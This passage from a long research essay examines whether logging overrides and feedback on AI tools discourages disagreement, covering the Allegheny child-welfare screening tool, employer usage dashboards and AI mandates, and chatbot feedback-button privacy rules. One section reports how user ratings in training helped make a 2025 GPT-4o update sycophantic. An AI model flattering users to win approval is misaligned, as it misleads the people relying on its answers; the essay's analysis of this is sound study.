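| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

Staff more than halved the gap that the tool would have produced alone. They screened out 22.3% of all Black children when the imagined policy would have screened them in, compared with 17.6% of white children. The threshold of 15 somewhat favours the staff, since it produces nearly the largest gap of any threshold from 10 to 20, but their decisions were less unequal at every threshold the researchers tried.

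In interviews, most of the staff said the tool scored families with a long history of using public services too high. Black families in the county have more such history on average, so correcting for it narrowed the racial gap, which one supervisor described as "not the intention, just the outcome".

The overrides did make screening less accurate by the tool's own standard, because the AFST was better than the staff at predicting the outcomes it was trained to predict. But staff were also trying to judge whether a child was in danger now, while the models predicted outcomes two years ahead. Whether the staff were right to disagree therefore depends on what the county wants an investigation to achieve, which can't be determined from an override log.

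In an econometric study, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) attribute more of the improvement to the tool. They compared reports involving Black and white children from 2010 to 2020, before and after the county introduced the AFST. They found that the tool narrowed the gap in investigations by 3.3 percentage points, and the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48% of the earlier gap. They checked the result for removals against reports that the law requires the county to investigate, which the tool could not have affected. Vaithianathan helped to design the AFST.

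Cheng and colleagues compare staff using the AFST with the tool alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues call this comparison "purely theoretical", which is fair, because nobody designed the tool to work without human supervision. Their own study compares staff using the tool with staff who had no tool, so the two studies are less opposed than they seem. In both comparisons, the table shows a smaller gap when staff and tool work together.

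The econometric result makes it harder to treat every discouraged override as a loss, because the improvements were concentrated among high-risk reports, where investigation was the default and overriding took the most effort.

### Monthly meetings about overrides

These figures don't show whether staff felt free to disagree. Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny. Several felt pressure not to disagree with the tool "too often". They had attended or heard about monthly meetings where an internal analytics team discussed how often staff overrode the mandatory label. Nobody knew whether the team had an acceptable rate in mind, but staff sensed that they had exceeded it in some months.

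One supervisor believed "someone's watching" to make sure staff send most high-risk reports for investigation. Another participant described going through a high score with a screener when the allegation seemed minor, "because you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some said they occasionally agreed with the score against their own judgement.

This is direct testimony of a chilling effect on overrides, and it is more specific than anything in the Polish material. Staff at least believed that the override count was being used to monitor them. But only 13 people were interviewed, and the pressure they describe came from a meeting and their guesses about it, not from a known penalty. The researchers were concerned enough about exposing participants that they removed even their codes from the most sensitive quotes.

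The same interviews contain other reasons to stop overriding. The tool's designers required supervisors to explain overrides in writing so that they would reflect, but staff found this tedious. The explanations were also meant to serve as feedback on the tool, but staff rarely heard back, and the replies they did get often explained why the score had been right. "There's no point," one participant said about giving feedback. Staff thought they disagreed with the tool less than before, partly because they were used to it and partly because they had given up on improving it. Missing overrides look the same in the log whether staff have given up or are afraid, but a promise not to punish anyone would help only those who are afraid.

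There was also pressure in the opposite direction from caseworkers, who have to carry out the investigations. A supervisor said they sometimes complained about being sent to families for no good reason. The supervisor found this hard to answer when the real reason was pressure to follow the score, because caseworkers don't see the score.

Staff elsewhere seem to have been less troubled. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (January 2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado, which uses a different tool from Allegheny's. The caseworkers ignored mid-range scores and noticed very high or low ones. When a score conflicted with their view, they said the algorithm put too much weight on the past and lacked context. They seldom changed their decisions to match the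 score, but Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to using algorithms.

The Douglas County staff were willing to criticise the scores in front of colleagues, so the presence of a risk score alone doesn't silence people. The transcripts also show how any log of agreement can be wrong. If a caseworker ignores a middling score but happens to reach a decision that fits it, the log will record that she agreed with the tool.

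### What a low override rate can mean

An override rate is the share of outputs that staff think are wrong multiplied by the share of those that they openly override. The log records only the result. Poland's rate would be 0.58% if counsellors disagreed with 0.58% of profiles and changed all of them, or if they disagreed with 29% and changed one in fifty. There would be no chilling effect in the first case. In the second, almost all disagreement would go unrecorded, whether from fear, haste or resignation, or because counsellors had already adjusted the answers.

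A higher override rate doesn't prove that staff feel free to disagree, either. Allegheny's supervisors overrode a fifth or more of the mandatory labels between 2016 and 2018, but staff there later said they sometimes agreed against their own judgement. The rate might have been even higher without the monthly meetings. The published figures end three years before the researchers visited in July 2021, so they can't show whether the pressure reduced overrides.

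Comparing decisions before and after a tool arrives doesn't resolve the problem. Before the AFST, Allegheny investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards it investigated 71%. The score may have persuaded staff, or the extra paperwork and the need to involve a supervisor may have discouraged them from overriding it. The share of all investigated reports in which the county opened a new case for the family rose from 18% to 21%, so at least some of the change was probably for the better.

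To find out whether staff are holding back disagreement, an agency needs evidence from outside the override log. It could ask staff to decide a sample of cases before they see the score, then check how often those who disagreed with the score keep their decision after seeing it. Some would change their minds for good reasons, so the agency would still need to compare records that name staff with records that don't.

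The fault in Allegheny's tool happened to produce errors that researchers could identify later. Staff overrode 43% of the false mandatory labels, which is the closest figure to a reporting rate from either agency, though it counts only one kind of error and some of the mislabelled families may have needed a visit anyway. A monthly count of overrides doesn't show what share of errors staff overrode. The analytics team could have learned more by checking what happened to the children in reports that supervisors screened out despite a mandatory label.

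## Office software that counts how staff use and reject AI

In Allegheny County, an analytics team had to compile the override counts that made staff uneasy. Office software now produces similar figures automatically. Employers that buy GitHub Copilot, Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT Enterprise can see how much their staff use the tool. Depending on the product, they can also read what staff typed or see how often staff accepted its suggestions.

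In November 2026 the Washington Post reported, in "Why mandating AI use in the workplace can backfire", that some employers require staff to use a set number of tokens (the fragments of text in which AI companies measure use) or log a certain amount of time on AI platforms. Long extracts from the article in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) describe a report co-written by Arvind Karunakaran, a management researcher at Stanford. The report found that mandates may raise productivity at first, but that employees later tend to feel devalued and then find ways to meet the requirement without thinking.

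### What each product shows the employer

A usage count shows refusal only as few prompts or none. An acceptance count is more direct evidence because it shows how often a person accepted what the tool offered. The text a person types may contain an explicit objection ("no, that clause is from the old contract"), along with anything else they mentioned.

| Product | Use | Acceptance | Typed text |
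|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Per person, by username | Per person, by username | Not in the usage reports |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Per person, names hidden by default | Not in the usage reports | Compliance staff can search it |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Per person, by name and email | Not in the usage reports | In compliance logs, if the workspace owner grants access |

GitHub records how many prompts each user sends to Copilot, its coding assistant, how many pieces of code Copilot generates and how many the user accepts. It doesn't count rejections, so a manager would have to infer them, and subtracting acceptances from generations gives a poor estimate. A prompt that produces three blocks of code counts as three generations, but a click to accept counts as only one acceptance. Clicking Copilot's Copy button also counts as accepting, but pressing Ctrl+C doesn't, so two programmers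 who use the same suggestions can have different acceptance rates. An accepted suggestion still counts if the programmer deletes it a minute later.

GitHub recommends acceptance-rate trends for judging whether developers trust Copilot's output. It also groups users by how they use the tool. People who regularly ask Copilot questions but don't apply any of its code can be classed as "passive users", the lowest group. Some of them may be careful programmers who read the answer and then write something better. GitHub cautions that the label doesn't mean inactivity, but its dashboard compares the group's output with everyone else's. If other users merge 20 batches of code a month and passive users merge 10, the dashboard shows a "2x multiplier". Keen programmers may both merge more code and try more features, so the multiplier doesn't show that Copilot caused the difference.

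Enterprise owners, billing managers and others with the right permission can download the per-user reports, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for Copilot usage metrics*, but only if the enterprise has enabled them in its policy settings. The records go back up to a year. GitHub leaves teams with fewer than five Copilot users out of the file that shows who belongs to which team, but the per-user report still lists those users' individual figures by username.

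Microsoft says its Copilot Dashboard shows figures only for groups of at least 10 employees by default, and that administrators can lower this minimum to no less than five. Administrators can also exclude chosen employees from the figures.

But the same dashboard can export a row for every user for every week of the past six months. Microsoft replaces names with codes but includes each person's part of the organisation and, if the employer has uploaded it, their job function. That might be enough to identify the only lawyer in a small office. The export is on by default for senior leaders and others with full access to the dashboard, but not for managers who can see only their own team. A global administrator can turn it off.

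A separate report lists how many prompts each employee without a paid Copilot licence sent to Copilot Chat, and on how many days. Microsoft says the report hides names unless the organisation chooses to show them. Microsoft's product notice *RM503860* (2025) announced similar counts for staff with a paid licence. None of these reports shows whether an employee kept what Copilot produced, so someone who asks for a draft email and throws it away looks the same as someone who sends it.

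Purview, Microsoft's compliance software, automatically logs who used Copilot, when and in which application, and which files Copilot opened. Microsoft says these audit records contain a number for each message but not its text. Investigators can read the text through eDiscovery, a type of search tool for legal cases and internal inquiries, according to Microsoft's training material. Microsoft says another part of Purview can also display data from prompts and responses.

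ChatGPT Enterprise shows users' names by default. OpenAI's *Workspace analytics for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes a spreadsheet with each user's name, email address, number of messages and rank in the workspace by messages sent. Owners, administrators and anyone with the "analytics viewer" role can see the analytics. OpenAI hides groups with fewer than 10 members, but only in a chart comparing what departments use ChatGPT for.

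OpenAI also offers optional surveys that ask staff whether ChatGPT has improved their productivity and the quality of their work. Employers can export the individual answers, with names and email addresses if one setting is on. With that setting on, the export would record by name any employee who said the tool hadn't helped.

Employers can get the conversations themselves through OpenAI's compliance logs, but only a workspace owner can grant access. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* says the logs include chats a user has locked with a PIN. The logs last 30 days, but an employer can keep downloading them and store the copies for as long as its policies allow.

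This documentation is direct evidence of what employers can see. It doesn't tell us how many of them look.

### Employers that expect staff to use AI

In a public memo to staff in April 2025, Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, said that using AI was now a basic expectation and that the company would add questions about AI use to performance and peer reviews. The consulting firm Accenture has told senior staff that they must show "regular adoption" of AI tools to be promoted, and tracks their use, according to Radical Compliance's *The Many Risks of Mandating Employee AI Usage* (2026).

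Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said on the podcast *Cheeky Pint* in August 2025 that he had ordered engineers to sign up for the company's AI coding tools by the end of the week. He then held a Saturday meeting with those who hadn't. Some had a good reason, such as having just returned from a trip, and he fired some of the others.

A usage target can make low use of AI look like refusal. If the target is 200 prompts a month, a salesperson who writes her own emails and sends only 40 prompts may have to explain the shortfall, whereas without a target she would just not have used a tool. The inference that she refused is often wrong, since she may have been on leave or had little work that suited the tool.

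Employers that set targets for AI use, however, penalize staff for using it too little, not for rejecting its answers. Someone who sends 200 prompts and ignores every reply has still met the target. These targets leave staff more room to disagree than naviHealth's length-of-stay target did, though a target for acceptance rates would be much more like naviHealth's.

Managers may also punish staff for using AI. In *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, Tangermann (2026) describes experiments in which supervisors trusted an employee's report 68% of the time if the employee hadn't used AI and 24% of the time if the employee had. An ambitious employee at a company with a target for AI use might reasonably send plenty of prompts and keep quiet about using the answers.

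### How staff met a target of 200 queries

The best evidence on use targets comes from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Chinese medical-device company it calls MedTech Corp. In March 2025 the company gave about 5,000 office, sales and research staff an AI assistant that could search its internal documents. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Staff who missed the target got a warning the first time and faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they missed it again.

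Under the mandate, another 31.2% of staff tried the assistant for the first time in April and 9.1% in May. After those two months, about 45% had still never sent a query, despite the threat of a fine.

Those who did use it mostly aimed for 200 queries. Twelve per cent of users submitted exactly that many, 95% submitted no more than 220, and activity surged towards the end of each month. The researchers, who had the full text of every query, classed 31% as repeated, personal or unrelated to work.

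Employees complained that 200 was too many, and in July headquarters halved the target in a memo that some branches took as an order and others as a guideline. Nineteen branches switched immediately, but 15 were still enforcing the old target in December. The researchers could therefore compare staff under the two targets in the same month.

Lowering the target cut usage by 29 queries per person per month, or about 30%. About 26 of those 29 were repeated or off-task. The change in useful queries was too small to distinguish from chance, and sales staff's monthly sales rose by 7%. The researchers think employees had been spending work time filling the quota.

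This is direct evidence that staff send queries just to meet a target. It doesn't show the effect of logging alone, since the company logged every query under both targets. It also doesn't show whether staff trusted the answers. A query count can make a bad tool look popular, because someone who gets a useless answer and asks again has sent two queries. Gong and colleagues considered this and concluded that most repeats were filler, since they clustered near the deadline and became less frequent when the target fell, although the tool hadn't changed.

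The evidence that mandates make people accept bad output is much weaker. One founder, Liu Peng, told The Digital Project Manager that faulty code written under a usage mandate had raised his company's computing bill by 22% in a month. He has since dropped the mandate. This is one founder's explanation of his own company's costs, and programmers also accept bad code when nobody tracks their use of AI.

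Pressure to use AI may affect feedback too. Hale (2026) reports in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* that employees have been lying about how much AI helps them. If so, an employer that asks its staff about a poor tool may get praise for it, which is worse than no answer.

### Has anyone been punished for what the records show?

Armstrong said he fired people at Coinbase for declining to sign up for AI tools, but nothing in his account suggests that he fired anyone for using the tools and rejecting their suggestions. The accounts of Shopify and Accenture don't describe a penalty for a low acceptance rate either. Amber Lynch's dismissal from naviHealth is closer to a penalty for rejecting AI suggestions, though her late paperwork leaves the reason in doubt.

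Sam Illingworth, who writes the newsletter *Slow AI*, stated on 30 September 2026 that nobody had yet shown an employer reading what an employee typed into a workplace AI tool and disciplining them for it. In *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, Illingworth (2026) writes that he has no evidence of anyone reading his own prompts, but he avoids putting anything personal in them.

His statement is plausible but almost impossible to confirm, because most disciplinary meetings are private and many dismissals end in a confidential settlement. One published judgment would refute it. The statement is also narrow, since it leaves out public chatbots. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that Samsung had banned staff from using such tools after engineers uploaded source code to ChatGPT, and had warned that breaches could lead to dismissal. Samsung was worried about leaked secrets, though, not its engineers' opinions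 of ChatGPT.

The closest case Illingworth describes, which did not involve AI, happened at a BT contact centre in Dundee. After a single report of misuse, the company went through three months of Microsoft Teams messages and dismissed two people over what they had written. It took them a year to win their unfair dismissal claims, with awards of £26,396 and £31,553. The judge found that the managers had made up their minds in advance.

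The BT case shows how a narrow complaint can lead an employer to read everything on file, and AI prompts are no harder to search than Teams messages. An employee who knew of the case might well avoid criticizing an AI tool in their prompts to it. It is unknown whether people do this.

### What research on workplace monitoring has found

Psychologists have studied electronic monitoring at work for decades, mostly in settings such as call centres and laboratory tasks, which are similar to monitored AI use but don't involve AI tools. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2022) pooled 94 samples with 23,461 people and found no evidence that monitoring improved performance. Monitoring increased stress whatever form it took, but workers had better attitudes when employers were open about it and made it less invasive.

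A second meta-analysis, by Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), gives these correlations with monitoring:

| Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as theft or deliberate slacking | 0.09 |

These effects are small. If half of a workforce were monitored, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen monitored worker was more stressed than an unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure for counterproductive behaviour is also hard to interpret, because employers may monitor people more closely where theft is already common.

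These averages could hide larger effects where monitoring carries a threat, as it did at naviHealth. But they give some reason to doubt that a usage dashboard alone will frighten most office staff, and more reason to doubt that it will make anyone work better. Neither meta-analysis measured whether people stop criticising the software they work with, the effect that matters most for refusal records.

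### Why employers count, and when they need names

Cost is one reason to track AI use by person. In June 2026 GitHub added each user's consumption of AI credits to its reports, partly to help customers budget for usage-based billing, according to GitHub's *AI credits consumed per user now in the Copilot usage metrics API* (2026). A total would be enough to set the budget, but finding a programmer who has used half of it takes per-person figures. Those figures need to cover only what each person spent, not which AI suggestions they accepted.

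Employers have a stronger case for recording names when the purpose is security, because an investigator looking into a leak has to know whose account was involved. OpenAI introduced its compliance tools for customers in fields such as finance and health care, which have to meet logging and audit requirements. Microsoft's audit records show when Copilot opened a sensitive file and when a prompt contained an attempt to bypass its safeguards.

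Employers also want to know whether the tools are any good, and low usage can mislead them. An online education company in China had an algorithm that matched prospective pupils with teachers for trial classes, but its sales staff underused it. According to CUHK Business School, researchers working with the company made its use compulsory for a time, at first only to test it fairly, and found that staff kept using it afterwards. Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI* presents the same research as a case for mandates. The research does suggest that some people reject tools they have never properly tried, but a temporary trial is very different from a permanent record of who complied.

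Employers can use GitHub's aggregated reports to find a tool's weak spots. The reports break down accepted suggestions by programming language and feature for a whole company, without usernames. If Copilot writes bad Python, its acceptance figures for Python should be low across the company. The figures won't show what was wrong with the code, so someone still has to ask the programmers. More than half of employees already have less say over new technology at work than they would like, according to a Gallup and Jobs for the Future survey that the Washington Post cites.

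## Feedback buttons in consumer chatbots

When a user presses thumbs-down on a consumer chatbot's answer, the company that runs the chatbot receives the surrounding conversation along with the rating. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may each use that conversation to improve their models, even if the user has opted out of training.

### What one thumbs-down sends

Suppose a tenant asks ChatGPT to help her write to her landlord, and explains that she is behind on the rent because depression has kept her off work. Ten messages later, ChatGPT gets the notice period wrong and she presses thumbs-down. She had turned off "Improve the model for everyone", so OpenAI would not otherwise have trained on the chat. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, her thumbs-down means the company may now train on the whole chat, including the part about her depression. OpenAI's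 *Data controls in ChatGPT* included the same rule on 4 November 2026.

When a user rates a response from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, Anthropic stores the whole conversation with the rating for up to five years, according to the company's *Is my data used for model training?* The stored conversation excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copied it into the chat.

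Google collects more when a user sends feedback. If the tenant had used Gemini with the "Keep activity" setting off, Google would normally have held her chat for 72 hours. Sending feedback would have given Google the last 24 hours of her chats, including any uploads and data from connected apps, according to the privacy FAQ, updated on 26 October 2026, that Google publishes with its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Once reviewers have looked at this material, Google can keep it for up to three years.

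Opting out of training doesn't prevent this at Anthropic either. Wheeler (2025) noted in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that the company may still process chats users report through its feedback buttons. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, records the same exception in the September 2026 policy.

OpenAI allows only authorised staff who need access for their work to read chats, and logs each time they do. According to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, only a small number of staff involved in training can access chats used to improve Claude.

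| Company and date of policy | What goes with the rating | Who may read it | How long it is kept | Overrides a training opt-out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | The entire conversation | Authorised staff | Not stated on its pages about training | Yes |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | The entire conversation | A few training staff | Up to 5 years | Yes |
| Google, October 2026 | The last 24 hours of chats, if "Keep activity" is off | Trained review teams | Up to 3 years | Yes |

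Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives a five-year retention period for feedback. In 2024 Anthropic gave the period as ten years, and the shorter one took effect in October 2025, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Anthropic removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but deleting a chat may not shorten the retention period for feedback on it, which *How long do you store my data?* lists separately.

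Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID before it uses feedback, and Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the user's account. This makes it harder to look up what a particular user complained about, but the conversation itself can still identify her, for example if she is a tenant whose letter to her landlord includes her name and address.

Companies have a good reason to want the conversation, because "No, I meant the other one" is useless without the messages before it. Most of the eBay users whom Frik and colleagues interviewed thought a record of the session could help fix a problem. But a company could let the tenant send only the answer about notice periods, or let her remove the messages about her health before sending the rest.

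These rules are worst for the people who care most about privacy. A user who has left training on gives up little by rating an answer, because the company may already train on the chat. For someone who has opted out, the rating cancels the opt-out for that conversation. If the rules discourage anyone from rating answers, they probably discourage mainly these users, so companies would hear less about errors in the chats that users most wanted to keep private.

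A rule about how feedback is used can deter users only if they know about it. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that when users give feedback, Anthropic shows a dialog box saying it may train on the chat. Other products are less clear. Frik and colleagues inspected 40 products with generative AI features, 32 of which collected feedback. When a feedback form had a privacy notice, it usually appeared only after the user had clicked thumbs up or down, and in some cases after the vote had been sent. Links to further information mostly led to general policies that rarely explained what happened to feedback.

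### When a court overrides deletion

OpenAI normally deletes a chat within 30 days of the user erasing it. Its privacy policy, which ConductAtlas quotes, makes exceptions for data the company has already de-identified or needs for security, safety or legal reasons.

The legal exception applied in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats users had asked it to erase, according to the commentary *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI*. OpenAI called the newspaper's demand "sweeping and unnecessary". It said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the preserved data, and that it would not hand the data to the newspaper or the court at that time.

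OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended in September 2025, but the company still had to keep those it had already saved. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld a separate order requiring OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified conversations sampled from years of ordinary logs.

Both orders came from a copyright case, and neither was about feedback. But a court can order a company to preserve a rated conversation as easily as any other. A conversation kept for five years could also be sought as evidence in far more lawsuits than one deleted after 30 days.

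News of the order might have discouraged some people from rating answers. OpenAI could check whether ratings fell afterwards, but the result would be hard to interpret because the company had withdrawn a model update only weeks earlier over a problem that users' ratings had helped to cause.

### How ratings helped to make ChatGPT a flatterer

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, or sycophantic.

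In this kind of training, the model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well. OpenAI had added the signal based on users' ratings and made changes involving memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial individually. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's early assessment that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

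Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Say a user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan, and the two signals score an honest answer and a flattering one like this:

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Users' ratings | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total if ratings count for 10% | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Total if ratings count for 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The flattering answer scores higher once ratings count for more than 37.5% of the total. This can happen even if every user rates honestly, since those who pressed thumbs-up may have liked being told that their plan was brilliant.

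Before launching a new model, OpenAI also tries it on a small number of users and looks at measures that include their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some testers had found the updated model slightly "off", but the positive reaction from users persuaded the company to launch it, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* Because OpenAI was using the same kind of signal to train the model and to judge it, the trial was a poor way to catch flattery.

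Users then complained that the model had become fawning, and OpenAI withdrew the update. The company admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and said it would change how it collected and used feedback to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

OpenAI's account is direct evidence that ratings can affect how a model treats all its users, though it doesn't separate the effect of ratings from that of the other changes. Ratings can also improve a model. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes how OpenAI used reports of false answers, submitted through ChatGPT's feedback buttons, along with other data to make GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts. A user who notices an error and doesn't report it therefore gives up a tiny influence on later models.

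But more ratings would probably not have prevented the flattery. Many of the people it affected were pleased with their answers, so their ratings would have rewarded it further. To catch it, OpenAI needed someone to check whether the answers were honest, even when users liked them.

### What the buttons leave out

Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Seventy-six per cent had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, but only 29% had written a comment. The researchers recruited many of the respondents because they had already given feedback, so these percentages don't describe ChatGPT users in general. Expressing a social or ethical concern was the least common of the survey's listed reasons for writing a comment.

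Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that the interface encourages quick, individual comments on performance and discourages anything broader. Users can't discuss an answer with each other through the buttons or revise their feedback. People who don't use ChatGPT can't give feedback this way, even if it affects them. Only 11% of users who had written comments received any follow-up.

The options also narrowed over time. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it invited people to describe possible harms in their own words on an online form and offered $500 in credits as prizes. By May 2024, a set of categories had replaced the open text box that users saw when they pressed thumbs-down.

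The survey can't show that the buttons caused people to concentrate on performance, because everyone used the same design. Most people may care more about wrong answers than about ethics. Frik and colleagues have better evidence, though from only 13 people. They asked eBay users to imagine a problem with an AI feature and show on a prototype how they would report it. Users readily chose the thumbs for unhelpful or irrelevant answers. For problems that seemed more serious, such as a potentially harmful answer, some skipped the thumbs and looked for a reporting option or customer support.

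A product that offers only thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons could therefore miss some of the most important reports, even if nobody is afraid to make them. Participants also doubted that they could judge whether something broke the law or violated someone's privacy. Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs buttons, adding a short list of problems and an optional comment box, and offering a separate "Report a problem" link.

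Clearer forms might also help with privacy. A thumbs-down alone doesn't show what was wrong with the tenant's letter, so someone at OpenAI would have to read the conversation to find out. If she could write "the notice period is two months, not one", the company might need only that comment and the faulty answer.

### Are people afraid to press thumbs-down?

No study isolates fear as a reason for not rating a chatbot's answers. Even the idea that few people rate them is hard to check. Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that the number of ChatGPT users who give feedback isn't freely available.

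The most direct evidence comes from 78 people in their survey who had not used any of the feedback options and were asked why.

| Reason | People |
|---|---|
| Unaware of the option | 27 |
| Not enough time or interest | 21 |
| Satisfied, so felt no need | 17 |
| Unsure how to do it | 7 |
| Other | 5 |
| Dissatisfied, but doubted feedback would lead to improvements | 1 |

The published reasons don't include privacy or fear. Anyone who was afraid may have been among the five who answered "other", or may have chosen lack of interest as the nearest fit. But 34 of the 78 didn't know about the buttons or weren't sure how to use them, and another 17 were satisfied. That leaves 27 people, about a third, who might have had a complaint and known how to make it. Most of them said they lacked the time or interest.

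Only one person selected doubt that feedback would help, but such doubt may be more common than this suggests. Some of the eBay users also doubted that anyone would read their feedback or fix the problem. Someone who expects to be ignored could easily report a lack of interest instead.

People worry about the privacy of their chats. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), and 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. On average, they disagreed that their own chats would stay private. Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, and 35% had discussed their finances. In *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted*, someone whose job involved reading privacy policies also admits to telling Claude things they wouldn't say out loud.

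Worry could stop people from rating a chatbot's answer even if it doesn't stop them from telling the chatbot about their health. Someone who asks about a rash gets an immediate answer but usually gets nothing for rating it, so a much smaller worry could be enough to deter the rating. On the other hand, people can keep a sensitive subject to themselves by not searching for it, whereas the tenant has already told OpenAI about her depression before she decides whether to rate the answer.

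Tran and colleagues also tested what would make sharing chats more acceptable. Each participant read 30 invented scenarios in which someone received their ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate this was from 0 to 100. Ratings did not differ detectably between a hospital and a big technology company as the recipient, or between research and advertising as the purpose. Collecting the data without telling people lowered the score by about 4 points compared with asking for consent. Leaving in personally identifying details lowered it by 2 points, and failing to anonymise the chats lowered it by just over 1.

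These effects are small. Even with consent, anonymisation and the removal of personal details, the estimated score for sharing chats with a hospital was 41, below the neutral point of 50. The scenarios were about sharing chats with other organisations, not rating answers, so they are only loosely comparable to feedback buttons. But the result suggests that separating feedback from users' accounts, as Anthropic and Google do, won't reassure people much.

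There is a little anecdotal evidence that the buttons themselves worry users. In *Thumbs up/down appear = Conversation used for training?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, o.auth described moving from a team account to a personal one and finding new thumbs buttons. They had turned training off and worried that the buttons meant OpenAI was using their data anyway. The buttons don't mean that, but pressing one would have allowed OpenAI to train on the conversation.

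Most of Frik and colleagues' participants were calmer. Reading a privacy notice mostly didn't change how they felt about giving feedback, although one was displeased to learn that a record of the session would be sent with the feedback. Only two mentioned that the company might also receive data they hadn't entered, such as their location or purchase history, so some of the others may have been calm because they didn't expect this.

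The most likely explanation is that most people who don't rate answers haven't noticed the buttons, have no complaint or can't be bothered. Fear could still deter a minority, such as the women who worried that the government might subpoena their chats about abortion, and a survey of 78 people could easily miss them.

A chatbot company could test whether sending the whole conversation with a rating discourages feedback. It could send the whole conversation for a randomly chosen half of users and only the rated answer for the other half, and tell all users exactly what will be sent before they rate. Both groups would need a single click, so effort couldn't explain a difference in thumbs-down rates. If people who had opted out of training rated more answers when only the rated answer was sent, the company would know that sending whole conversations was reducing their feedback.

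## Studies of self-censorship under surveillance

People who avoid rating a chatbot's answers out of fear may not admit it when asked. Researchers who study government surveillance have tried to avoid this problem by measuring what people do after learning that someone may be monitoring them. The best-known studies look at behaviour after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme for collecting data from Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other technology companies. Afterwards, people read less about terrorism on Wikipedia and made fewer Google searches that might look suspicious, though surveillance may not be the only reason.

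None of these studies involved an AI tool, so their evidence comes from similar settings. How well it applies to AI tools depends partly on why people hold back.

### Fear of punishment, loss of privacy, or conformity

The standard legal explanation for self-censorship is fear of punishment. Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, described people giving up a lawful activity because they feared the law would punish them. For example, a newspaper might drop a true story about a politician because it isn't sure of winning a libel case.

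Other legal scholars, including Daniel Solove, extended this to the fear of losing privacy. Someone might avoid looking up a disease because they don't want a stranger to know they have it, even though the search is legal.

Jonathon Penney, also a legal scholar, thinks both explanations are too narrow. In *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), he argues that people under surveillance mostly conform to what they take to be the social norm. They may fall silent, but they may also say and do things because they think others approve. Penney has since written a book on the subject, *Chilling Effects*.

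The three explanations predict different behaviour from the housing clerk who disagrees with the AI system's repair rankings. If she fears punishment, she will override the rankings less often when she expects a bad appraisal. If she is worried about privacy, she may still override them but leave out the typed reason because it mentions a child's asthma. If she conforms, she will override them about as often as she thinks her colleagues do, which could be more often than she otherwise would.

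Her employer could help with the first problem by banning the use of overrides in appraisals, and with the second by restricting who can read the typed reasons, but neither would change her idea of what a normal clerk does.

American courts have been sceptical of claims that surveillance chills speech. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the Army's collection of data on civilians, holding that a "subjective" chill wasn't enough without a specific harm or the threat of one. In 2013 it dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance partly because the feared harm was too speculative. Schauer conceded that his assumptions about human behaviour were "most likely unprovable". Chilling is hard to measure because researchers have to count what people would have said or read but didn't. The Snowden leaks made this easier by giving researchers a date when public knowledge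 of surveillance suddenly changed.

### Wikipedia articles about terrorism

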